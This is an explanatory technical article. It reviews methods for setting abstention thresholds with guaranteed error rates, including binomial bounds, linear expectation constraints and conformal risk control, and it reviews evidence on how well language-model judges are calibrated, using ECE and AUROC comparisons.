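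The 8.9% is the share of all problems the model answered wrongly, not the selective error rate, which counts only the problems it chose to answer. The model could have solved at most 20.9% of the problems before the change, so the cautious version solved at most 17.8%. At least a third of the answers it gave were therefore still wrong, which is far better than before but too many for a user to rely on them safely.

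Arora and colleagues also compared GracefulRL with RLCR plus a confidence threshold, using two small Qwen3 models. GracefulRL gave more correct answers at a lower error rate, but users can only choose among the five levels of caution used in training, whereas a confidence score allows any threshold. Neither method guarantees an error rate by itself, because that requires setting the threshold on labelled examples.

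## How can a threshold guarantee an error rate?

One can guarantee an error rate by testing a threshold on labelled examples and accepting it only if its error rate there is somewhat below the target. The size of this margin depends on the method. An exact binomial bound needs a wide margin, but gives a strong guarantee for the particular threshold in use. A linear constraint needs almost no margin, but its published proof has a gap and the error rate can exceed the target. Conformal risk control has a sound proof and needs only a narrow margin, but it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model abstains on. That share can be low even when many of the answers given are wrong.

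The calibration set has $n$ labelled cases. At a threshold $\tau$, the model answers $m$ of them and gets $k$ of those wrong. The risk level $\alpha$ is the highest error rate the user accepts.

### Why a threshold can look safe and still fail

Suppose the user accepts an error rate of 10%, and at some threshold the model answers 200 calibration cases and gets 20 wrong. The threshold passes the naive rule because 20 out of 200 is 10%, but the count depends on which cases happened to be in the calibration set. If the true selective error rate at this threshold is 12%, the chance of seeing 20 errors or fewer is still 23%, and if the true rate is only just above 10%, the chance is 56%.

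Searching for a threshold makes this worse. A developer who tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes will tend to pick one that did well on the calibration set by chance. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested such a rule on judges that pick the better of two replies, with a target error rate of 10%. Averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, the error rate among accepted verdicts was above 10% for all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and reached 12.4% in the worst case.

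### An exact binomial bound

The first construction asks how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors observed:

1. Fix a threshold before looking at the calibration labels.
2. Count the accepted cases $m$ and the errors among them $k$.
3. Find the highest true error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$, such as 5%.
4. Use the threshold if this upper bound is at most $\alpha$. Otherwise, abstain on everything.

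The bound dates from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. It assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Whether the model answers a case depends only on that case's own confidence score, so the accepted cases are independent too, and each is wrong with the same probability $R$, the true selective error rate. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin. The upper bound is:

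$$\hat{R} = \sup\{\, r : P(\text{Bin}(m, r) \le k) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The bound falls below the true error rate only if the observed number of errors is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has probability under $\delta$. Such counts occur with probability at most $\delta$, so the bound is at or above the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$.

In practice one can skip the bound and check directly whether so few errors would be unlikely at an error rate of exactly $\alpha$:

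$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{m-i} \le \delta$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 200 accepted cases, this sum is 3.2% for 12 errors and 5.7% for 13. The threshold therefore passes with 12 errors (an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate) and fails with 13 (10.1%). With no errors, the sum is $0.9^m$, which is 5.2% for 28 cases and 4.7% for 29, so a threshold needs at least 29 accepted cases to pass even if none of them are errors.

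Because of this caution, thresholds that meet the target error rate often fail the test. With 200 accepted cases, a threshold with a true error rate of 5% passes about 80% of the time, but one with a true rate of 8% passes only 18% of the time.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proves that the bound holds for a fixed threshold and applies it to judges that check facts. COIN, an earlier method, uses the same kind of upper bound to set thresholds for question answering.

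The 95% confidence level means that at most 5% of calibration sets would lead the method to approve an unsafe threshold. It doesn't mean that an approved threshold is safe with 95% probability. If the only candidate threshold has a true error rate of 12%, every approval is a mistake, although with 200 accepted cases the method would approve it only about 0.4% of the time.

### Trying more than one threshold

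A user rarely knows a good threshold in advance, so they usually have to test several. Each extra test at the 5% significance level is another chance to approve an unsafe threshold by luck. Two standard methods correct for this.

The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each one must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. The chance that any unsafe threshold passes is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, so the user can choose the most permissive threshold that passed. To pass with 200 accepted cases, a threshold can have at most 8 errors instead of 12, and a threshold with no errors needs 57 accepted cases instead of 29.

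Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$. It orders the thresholds beforehand, usually from strict to permissive, and tests each at the full 5%. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. This is valid because the procedure can end on an unsafe threshold only if it approves the first unsafe one in the order, which has a probability of at most 5%. This holds even if some later thresholds are safe again.

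The sequence has to start at a threshold likely to accept enough cases, because a threshold that accepts fewer than 29 can't pass at $\alpha = 0.10$, and the search stops at the first failure. Taken literally, the single-threshold rule in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* has this problem, because it requires every stricter threshold to pass too, including those that accept only one or two cases. Even with a suitable starting point, a few unlucky errors early on can stop the search before it reaches thresholds that would have passed.

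Both corrections fit into Learn-then-Test, a framework from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above $\alpha$, and it corrects for the number of tests. The user can then pick any threshold whose hypothesis was rejected. The binomial test is one option within the framework, which also covers other kinds of error and systems with several settings.

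The Bonferroni correction reduces coverage only slightly when the list of thresholds is short, but greatly when it is long. Badshah and colleagues set two thresholds together, one for the judge's verdict from memory and one for its verdict after a web search. They tried every pair of observed scores, which can mean a million pairs with 1,000 calibration cases. The correction cut coverage from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA with a 10% error limit, and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA with a 20% limit.

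They therefore used the uncorrected search for their main results, and the average error rates stayed below the targets. But they acknowledge that the proof does not cover thresholds found this way. They also point out that the correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases and so their measured error rates tend to be too high or too low together. Testing only a short list of thresholds makes the correction much less strict. Wang and colleagues used 20 candidates, which they took from the confidence scores of a separate set of questions so that the candidates did not depend on the test data.

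### The linear constraint

The second construction, linear expectation constraints (LEC), tries to avoid the wide margin. It gives each case a loss:

- An accepted wrong answer has a loss of $1-\alpha$.
- An accepted right answer has a loss of $-\alpha$.
- An abstention has a loss of 0.

At $\alpha = 0.10$, each error adds 0.9 to the loss and each right answer subtracts 0.1, so nine right answers offset one error. If the model answers at least some of the time, its selective error rate is at most $\alpha$ exactly when its expected loss is at most zero, so we can limit a simple sum instead of a ratio.

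To set the threshold, one sorts the calibration cases from most to least confident and adds up the losses. The rule picks the most permissive threshold at which the total is at most −1. Since the total is the number of errors minus $\alpha$ times the number of accepted cases, the condition is:

$$k - \alpha m \le -1$$

With 200 accepted cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, this allows 19 errors, one fewer than the naive rule. A threshold with no errors needs only 10 accepted cases.

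The argument in Badshah and colleagues' SCOPE paper assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration and test cases would not change their joint distribution. This is a weaker assumption than independence. For example, cases drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool are exchangeable but not independent. The calibration losses total at most $-1$ and the loss on the new case is at most $1-\alpha$, so the total over all $n+1$ cases is at most $-1 + (1-\alpha) = -\alpha$. If the new case has the same expected loss as the average of all $n+1$ cases, its expected loss is at most $-\alpha/(n+1)$, which is below zero.

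The condition in the last step may not hold. The rule selects a threshold at which the calibration cases had low loss, without using the new case, so the new case's expected loss can be higher than the average.

A single unsafe threshold shows this. Suppose the only available threshold has a true error rate of 12%. With 200 accepted cases, it makes 19 or fewer errors 16% of the time, and the rule then approves it. The other 84% of the time, the rule abstains on everything, so those runs add no correct answers to lower the average error rate. Across all the answers the system gives, 12% are wrong, although the published argument would also apply here and put the rate below 10%.

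The full LEC rule searches every observed score, and whether the constraint holds can change back and forth as the threshold gets more permissive. At $\alpha = 0.20$, five right answers bring the total to −1, so the constraint holds. An error then raises the total to −0.2, and the constraint fails. Four more right answers bring it back to −1, and the constraint holds again. Since the rule takes the most permissive threshold that passes, it can skip over several that fail and select one that passed by luck.

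Wang and colleagues, who include some of LEC's creators, found an exact counterexample of this kind. The model is always right on its most confident 10% of cases, always wrong on the next 10%, right on the next 40% and wrong on the last 40%. With an error limit of 20%, a threshold is safe if it accepts up to 12.5% of cases or between 50% and 62.5%. They enumerated every pattern of 25 calibration cases and found that LEC's selective error rate was 20.8%. Following the LEC paper's formula literally, instead of its step-by-step algorithm, lets the threshold move up to the next observed score and raises the error rate to 25.0%.

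An excess of 0.8 points is small, and LEC mostly stays close to its error limit on real data. Wang and colleagues tested it on 60 combinations of dataset, model and error limit. The average selective error rate exceeded the limit in 21 of them, often by a few tenths of a point. The worst cases were on TriviaQA with a limit of 5%, where Qwen2.5-7B answered only 2.6% of questions and got 7.3% of those wrong. The excess error rate equals the expected loss per case divided by coverage, so a tiny positive loss becomes a large excess when the model answers few questions.

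SCOPE uses the same constraint and proof step, so it seems to have the same gap. Its average error rates in the main tests were between 9.7% and 9.9% for a limit of 10%, which suggests that the gap did little harm there. But those results cover only a few datasets and can't replace a proof.

### Conformal risk control of the overall wrong-answer rate

The third construction avoids this problem by using a different loss, which is 1 if the model gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. A more permissive threshold can then never lower the loss, because additional right answers don't offset wrong ones. Conformal risk control, another method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives an exact guarantee for losses that change in only one direction as the threshold loosens.

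Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, spell out the rule for a model that solves maths problems under a token limit:

1. Compute $j = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, which is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down.
2. Sort the wrong calibration answers from most to least confident.
3. Set the cutoff at the confidence of the $j$-th wrong answer, and answer only when confidence is strictly higher.
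4. If there are fewer than $j$ wrong answers, accept every valid answer. If $j$ is 0, abstain on everything.

With 1,000 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.10$, $j$ is 100, so the rule accepts at most 99 wrong calibration answers. At this $\alpha$, the rule needs at least 9 calibration cases to accept any answers.

We can see why this works by ranking all the wrong answers, from the calibration cases and the new case together, by confidence. The model gives a wrong answer to the new case only if that answer is among the top $j$. At most $j$ of the $n+1$ cases can be in the top $j$, and under exchangeability each case is equally likely to be the new one. The chance that the model gives a wrong answer is therefore at most $j/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. This bound already accounts for choosing the cutoff from the calibration data, so no correction is needed.

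However, the selective error rate can be far above the limit. Chen and Li report that, with a limit of 6.5%, their system answered 5.8% of one set of hard maths problems wrongly and 16.6% correctly, so about 26% of the answers it gave were wrong.

### What each method promises

| | Binomial bound | Linear constraint (LEC) | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors counted among | answers given | answers given | all cases |
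| Promise | the chosen threshold is safe, except for at most a share δ of calibration sets | the error rate is at most α on average over calibration sets | the error rate is at most α on average over calibration sets |
| Assumption | independent draws from one distribution | exchangeability | exchangeability |
| Valid if the same data choose the threshold? | yes, with a correction for trying several | no | yes |

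If an error limit holds only on average over calibration sets, the error rate can still exceed it for the one set a user normally has. For example, suppose conformal risk control uses 1,000 independent calibration cases and a limit of 10%, and the model makes plenty of errors. The actual overall wrong-answer rate would be above 10% for nearly half of all possible calibration sets, although it would rarely exceed 12%. For LEC, the average also gives more weight to calibration sets that lead to more answers, because it is the expected number of errors divided by the expected number of answers.

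The next table gives the largest number of errors each rule for the selective error rate allows when $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$. It omits conformal risk control because that method's limit depends on the size of the whole calibration set.

| Accepted calibration cases | Naive rule | Linear constraint | Binomial bound, one threshold | Binomial bound, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
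| 29 | 2 | 1 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 200 | 20 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 199 | 177 | 162 |

More labelled data narrows the gap. The binomial bound for a single threshold allows an observed error rate of 6% with 200 accepted cases and almost 9% with 2,000. The linear constraint always allows one error fewer than the naive rule, so it offers little protection against a sample with unusually few errors. If the true error rate is 12%, the linear constraint approves the threshold 16% of the time with 200 accepted cases, compared with 23% for the naive rule and 0.4% for the binomial bound.

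### Repairing the linear constraint

Two papers from 2026 try to repair LEC, and both give something up.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) weakens the guarantee so that it holds only as the size of the calibration set approaches infinity. Its rule accepts a threshold only if that threshold and every stricter one meet the constraint. In tests of two models on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, with an error limit of 15%, coverage was 46.2%, compared with 49.5% for LEC. The error rate exceeded the limit in 12.5% of random splits, compared with 25.5% for LEC.

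However, the rule as defined could not have produced these results. It requires the running total of losses to be about −0.85 or lower at every step, starting with the most confident case, but after one case the total cannot be below −0.15. The rule therefore always abstains, as it would at any limit below 50%. The experiments presumably used a different version, perhaps one that ignores the first few cases.

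Another comparison in the paper is hard to explain. When Lin and Dong removed the requirement about stricter thresholds, the rule needed a total of about −0.85, almost the same as LEC's −1, yet it exceeded the limit in 65% of splits on CoQA. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about how LEC and its repair compare.

Wang and colleagues keep a guarantee for finite data, and pay for it with more labels and fewer answers. Their method, SC-LEC, splits the labelled data by purpose:

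1. Use one part to choose a list of candidate thresholds from the confidence scores alone.
2. Use a second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the expected loss of each candidate. Among those with a bound below zero, pick the one furthest below as a safe starting point. Its distance from zero is the safety margin, $\eta$.
3. Use the margin to decide how many calibration cases beyond the starting point the threshold may move, before looking at the third part of the data.
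4. On the third part, choose the most permissive threshold within that window at which the total loss is zero or less.

The idea is that the safe starting point pays for the risk of moving further. If the window contains $h$ cases, the chance that a new case falls between the starting point and the final threshold is at most $h/(n+1)$. Even if all such cases were wrong, they would add at most $(1-\alpha)h/(n+1)$ to the expected loss. The window is therefore safe if:

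$$(1-\alpha)\,h \le (n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is an upper limit on the chance that the starting point looks unsafe on the third part of the data. In one run on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the margin was 0.0806 with 2,738 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.20$. Since $q$ was negligible, the threshold could move past as many as 275 cases.

The method guarantees that, with a probability of at least 95% over the data in the first two steps, the error rate is at most $\alpha$ on average over possible data in the later steps. It requires independent draws, whereas LEC assumes only exchangeability. Wang and colleagues derive a second version from a more general stability argument, but it allows a narrower window and could not answer any questions on TriviaQA with a limit of 20%.

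They also compared SC-LEC with Learn-then-Test, which used binomial tests with a Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds. The table shows coverage at an error limit of 20%, with the selective error rate in brackets. LEC and Learn-then-Test used the same number of labels, and SC-LEC used more than twice as many.

| | LEC | Learn-then-Test | SC-LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% (16.0%) | 99.9% (16.0%) | 77.5% (7.8%) |
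| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 94.7% (20.0%) | 85.9% (16.8%) | 60.7% (8.8%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% (20.2%) | 55.9% (16.1%) | 39.0% (10.4%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% (19.9%) | 25.6% (14.1%) | 0.4% (12.2%) |

SC-LEC left much of the permitted error unused. In the first row, the model gets 16% of all questions wrong, so it could answer all of them within the permitted error, but SC-LEC abstained on more than a fifth. This is partly because it chooses the starting point with the widest margin. When Wang and colleagues instead started from the most permissive threshold that passed, coverage rose to almost 100% in that row, and from 39.0% to 53.2% for Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA.

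The margins on TriviaQA were small because the models got only 45 to 61% of the questions right, which left fewer questions they could safely answer. The margin equals coverage times the gap between $\alpha$ and the selective error rate, so a threshold that accepts few questions has a small margin even if nearly all the accepted answers are right. Poor ranking was not the cause, since AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.84, about the same as on CommonsenseQA.

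Learn-then-Test had higher coverage than SC-LEC in 51 of the 60 combinations, the same coverage in three, and lower coverage by at most 0.25 points in the other six. The Learn-then-Test guarantee is also more useful, because it applies to the threshold in use instead of an average over thresholds that other calibration sets might have produced. Its coverage was about 8 to 9 points lower than LEC's in the last three rows of the table. For someone with a few thousand independent labelled examples, that loss seems reasonable in exchange for a valid proof, and running binomial tests on a short list of thresholds looks like the better default.

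## How well do language model judges know when they are wrong?

Most judges are overconfident, especially when they have to work out the answer to tell a good reply from a bad one. But some current judges are much less confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones, at least on tasks with a clear right answer. Reasoning makes judges more accurate on maths and code, but there is much less evidence that it improves their calibration.

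### How overconfident are judges?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of replies to questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One reply in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. They measured confidence by asking the judge to state a number from 0 to 100 with its verdict, by running the judge ten times and taking the share of runs that agreed with the majority, and, for some models, by reading the probabilities of the tokens that name the two replies.

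| | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.130 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.185 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7% | 0.273 | 0.181 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 0.310 | 0.151 | – |
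| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.7% | 0.327 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 0.362 | 0.479 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 0.305 | 0.144 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.9% | 0.570 | 0.674 | 0.661 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

(The accuracy column is for the runs with stated confidence.)

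Some of these accuracies are far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The most likely reason is that a verdict counted as right only if the judge picked the correct reply in both orders of presentation, a rule under which random guessing would score 25%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports single-verdict accuracies on the same 350 pairs of 71.7% for GPT-4.1 and 64.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, both about 8 points higher than in the table. If this scoring rule is the reason, the table overstates the judges' overconfidence in single verdicts, but not by enough to make the weaker judges look well calibrated.

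Running the judge ten times made ECE worse for most of the ordinary chat models. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict nearly every time, so their average confidence was around 97 to 99%. DeepSeek-R1 and the two distilled models became better calibrated, probably because their chains of thought differed enough between runs to produce different verdicts on hard pairs.

Only DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had lower (better) Brier scores with their stated confidence than if they had stated their overall accuracy every time (0.13 against 0.18 for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.16 against 0.17 for Qwen3-235B).

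### Do newer judges do better?

Li and colleagues tested much newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated a probability for each possible verdict. They also tested JEV, a commercial model that returns these probabilities directly, without writing text. Besides JudgeBench, they used 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a broader and mostly easier set that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

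GPT-6's confidence had an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench and 0.907 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.875 and 0.745 for JEV. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was wrong in only 2.0% of the verdicts where its confidence was at least 0.9.

A highly accurate judge can still be confident when it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 87.4% of the JudgeBench pairs right, but it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 on 68% of its errors, compared with 25% for GPT-6. Gemini made about 30 of these confident errors and GPT-6 made about 6. On RewardBench, Gemini was more accurate than GPT-6, and they made about the same number of confident errors.

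Judges sometimes look overconfident because the labels they are scored against are wrong. On HaluEval, where judges decide whether supplied evidence supports an answer, GPT-6 seemed to make 32 errors in a subset of 240 answers. After a researcher who could not see the labels or the verdicts checked the disputed answers, only 4 of the 32 still counted as errors.

The judges did worst on general responses with no reference text to check them against. Human annotators found hallucinations in half of the 200 responses. GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotators 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 96%. JEV agreed 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, so it was no better than chance at identifying JEV's errors. Label errors might explain part of this result too.

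Writing style can also mislead a judge without lowering its confidence. JEV's AUROC was 0.84 when both replies had the same style, but 0.76 when the wrong reply was more elaborate. Of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong reply was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the right reply was more elaborate.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Badshah and colleagues compared several confidence scores on pairs of replies for which people had recorded a preference. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chat assistants, token probability had an ECE of 0.239 and an AUROC of 0.658. Verbalized confidence had a much better ECE, 0.146, but its AUROC was 0.497.

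The judge was right 73% of the time, and each verdict had two confidence scores, one from token probability and one that the judge stated. If the judge was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 97% by token probability and 88% by its own statement. The stated scores were closer to its accuracy, but they were no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, so recalibration could fix only the token probabilities.

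Badshah and colleagues tested four judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on three datasets. Verbalized confidence had a better ECE than token probability in 10 of the 12 judge-dataset combinations, but its AUROC was always between 0.45 and 0.50. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4-turbo, a stronger judge of the time, was only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.55 on two datasets.

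GPT-6's AUROC of about 0.9 also comes from stated probabilities, so verbalized confidence can be useful for judges. Badshah and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested judges on RewardBench, though with different samples. The older judges were at chance on it, while GPT-6 reached 0.894. GPT-6 is far more capable and reasons before it answers, so the comparison does not show which of these made the difference.

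### Simulated Annotators

People often disagree about which of two replies is better, and a judge should be less confident when they do. Jung and colleagues therefore had the judge imitate several annotators. They collected five examples of each of five people's preferences, put one person's examples in the prompt at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. If $E_j$ is the set of examples from annotator $j$ and $p(y \mid x, E_j)$ is the probability of verdict $y$ on pair $x$, the confidence for $N$ annotators is:

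$$c = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

If four prompts give the first reply a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1, the confidence is 0.74.

The table shows GPT-4-turbo's results on AlpacaEval, which contains chat assistant replies, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. In one variant, each example used the annotators' majority preference instead of one person's. In another, the researchers assigned the preferences at random.

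| | AlpacaEval ECE | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR ECE | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random preferences | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority preferences | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual preferences | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

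Simulating diverse preferences helps, as Jung and colleagues conclude, but random preferences gave 75 to 85% of the improvement in ECE, so most of that gain seems to come from averaging over several different prompts. Real preferences mattered more for ranking on TL;DR, where random ones barely raised AUROC.

The confidence scores tracked human disagreement. The researchers collected three to five new annotations for each pair of replies in a set of real chatbot conversations. An average of 90% of the annotators agreed with the majority on pairs where a system using these scores gave a verdict, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained. The two groups did not differ significantly in how similar the paired replies were in length or wording, so the system was probably not just abstaining when the replies looked alike.

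### Asking in both orders

Many judges favour a reply because of its position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this on LLMBar, a benchmark of how well replies follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the two replies swapped places, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

Badshah and colleagues' Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE) uses both orders. Let $p_{\text{fwd}}$ be the probability that the judge prefers reply A when A comes first, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ the probability that it prefers the same reply when A comes second. BPE averages the two and computes the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the average is 0.5:

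$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}\right) \qquad s = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

The verdict is A if $\bar p$ is above 0.5 and B if it is below. Here are three hypothetical pairs:

| | A first | A second | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference for A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Preference for A with some position bias | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.63 |
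| Almost pure position bias | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the judge prefers A with 95% confidence when A comes first and B with 90% confidence when B comes first. A single call would therefore produce a confident verdict that depends almost entirely on the order. Averaged over both orders, the judge's confidence in A is 0.525, so it has hardly any preference between the replies themselves. Whenever the order changes the verdict, the average confidence cannot exceed 0.75, so a threshold above 0.75 rejects all such cases.

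A simpler method asks the judge in both orders and checks only whether the verdicts agree. It would treat the last two rows as the same, while BPE distinguishes them. All of BPE's benefit comes from the averaging, because the entropy falls steadily as the average moves away from 0.5 and so adds nothing to the ranking.

Badshah and colleagues' results for two judges on MT-Bench were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B ECE | AUROC | Qwen2.5-14B ECE | AUROC |
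|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one order | 0.239 | 0.658 | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.146 | 0.497 | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.174 | 0.594 | 0.182 | 0.600 |
| Agreement between orders | 0.193 | 0.656 | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| BPE | 0.143 | 0.685 | 0.174 | 0.777 |

BPE had a higher AUROC than one-order token probability for every judge and dataset, but the gain ranged from 0.001 to 0.073 and was tiny for Llama-3.1-70B. Verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than BPE in 7 of the 12 combinations, and in all of them it ranked verdicts no better than chance. Choosing between these two scores by ECE alone would therefore often have meant choosing verbalized confidence, even though BPE was better at ranking verdicts.

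The comparison with Simulated Annotators is probably unfair. Badshah and colleagues counted how many of the five simulated annotators voted for the majority verdict, so confidence could only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Jung and colleagues averaged the annotators' probabilities, which keeps much more information. This could explain why Simulated Annotators ranked verdicts worse than plain token probability in one paper and better in the other. BPE still needs fewer calls, two instead of five, and no example annotations.

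Averaging over the two orders cannot remove a bias that is the same in both orders, such as a preference for elaborate replies. Averaging may also matter less for newer judges. JEV's verdict depended on the order in 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or more in only 3 of those 95.

### Agreement between different judges

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask several models and see whether they agree. Tian and colleagues combined their judges' verdicts by majority vote, which gave an accuracy of 80.0% and an ECE of 0.108, better than any single judge's stated confidence. They also gave all the verdicts and explanations to one more model, which made the final decision. With Qwen3-235B as the final judge, accuracy rose to 86.3% and ECE fell to 0.064. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 49.7% and ECE was 0.441, so a poor final judge can do much worse than a majority vote.

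Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than it looks, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that JEV made when checking replies to medical questions. Three other judges repeated JEV's error in 55.8% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent given the question type and the label. They repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

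Asking the same judge repeatedly also produces correlated errors. For panels made up of copies of one judge, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that predictions of the majority vote's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar when they assumed independent errors. Allowing for correlated errors cut this to 0.8 points. Agreement among five judges therefore does not amount to five independent pieces of evidence.

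### Probes for reasoning judges

Confidence is hard to estimate for reasoning judges because their token probabilities are usually close to 1 and sampling many chains of thought takes a lot of compute. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, instead trained a linear probe on the judge's hidden state at the last token, minimising the Brier score of the probe's predictions. The middle layers worked best. The prompt also told the judge to express its uncertainty in words before the verdict, so that the hidden state could reflect any hedging.

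The researchers trained the probes on about 23,000 labelled pairs from another benchmark and tested them on JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table includes three judges from the J1 family, trained with reinforcement learning to reason about verdicts, and the general models they came from. The general models also wrote out their reasoning.

| | JudgeBench ECE, stated → probe | RewardBench ECE, stated → probe | JudgeBench AUROC, stated → probe |
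|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 → 0.119 | 0.038 → 0.145 | 0.468 → 0.524 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 0.263 → 0.135 | 0.007 → 0.190 | 0.535 → 0.554 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.045 → 0.067 | 0.580 → 0.581 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 0.155 → 0.074 | 0.078 → 0.140 | 0.620 → 0.632 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.027 → 0.106 | 0.692 → 0.712 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 0.113 → 0.048 | 0.043 → 0.128 | 0.689 → 0.691 |

On JudgeBench, the probes cut ECE by at least a third, and sometimes by half or more, using about a tenth of the compute needed to sample ten verdicts. But AUROC rose by at most two points for five of the six judges. The probes mostly lowered confidence to a more suitable level and did little to identify which verdicts were wrong. For a user who sets a threshold on labelled data, they would be only slightly better than asking the judge.

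On RewardBench, the probes made ECE worse for all six judges. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probes are cautious, while the judges' high stated confidence fits this benchmark because it is easy and they are usually right. They argue that such caution is desirable in medicine or law, but it is still miscalibration. The result suggests that a probe's corrections may not carry over to data of a different difficulty.

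### Reasoning makes judges more accurate on some tasks

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by an average of 10.5 points, and it used 1.8 times the compute. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used about eight times the compute.

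The gain from thinking varied widely across tasks. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on reasoning tasks and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat comparisons, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat. On safety, thinking raised accuracy from 84% to 88%, while using a written list of criteria without thinking raised it to 95%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with thinking.

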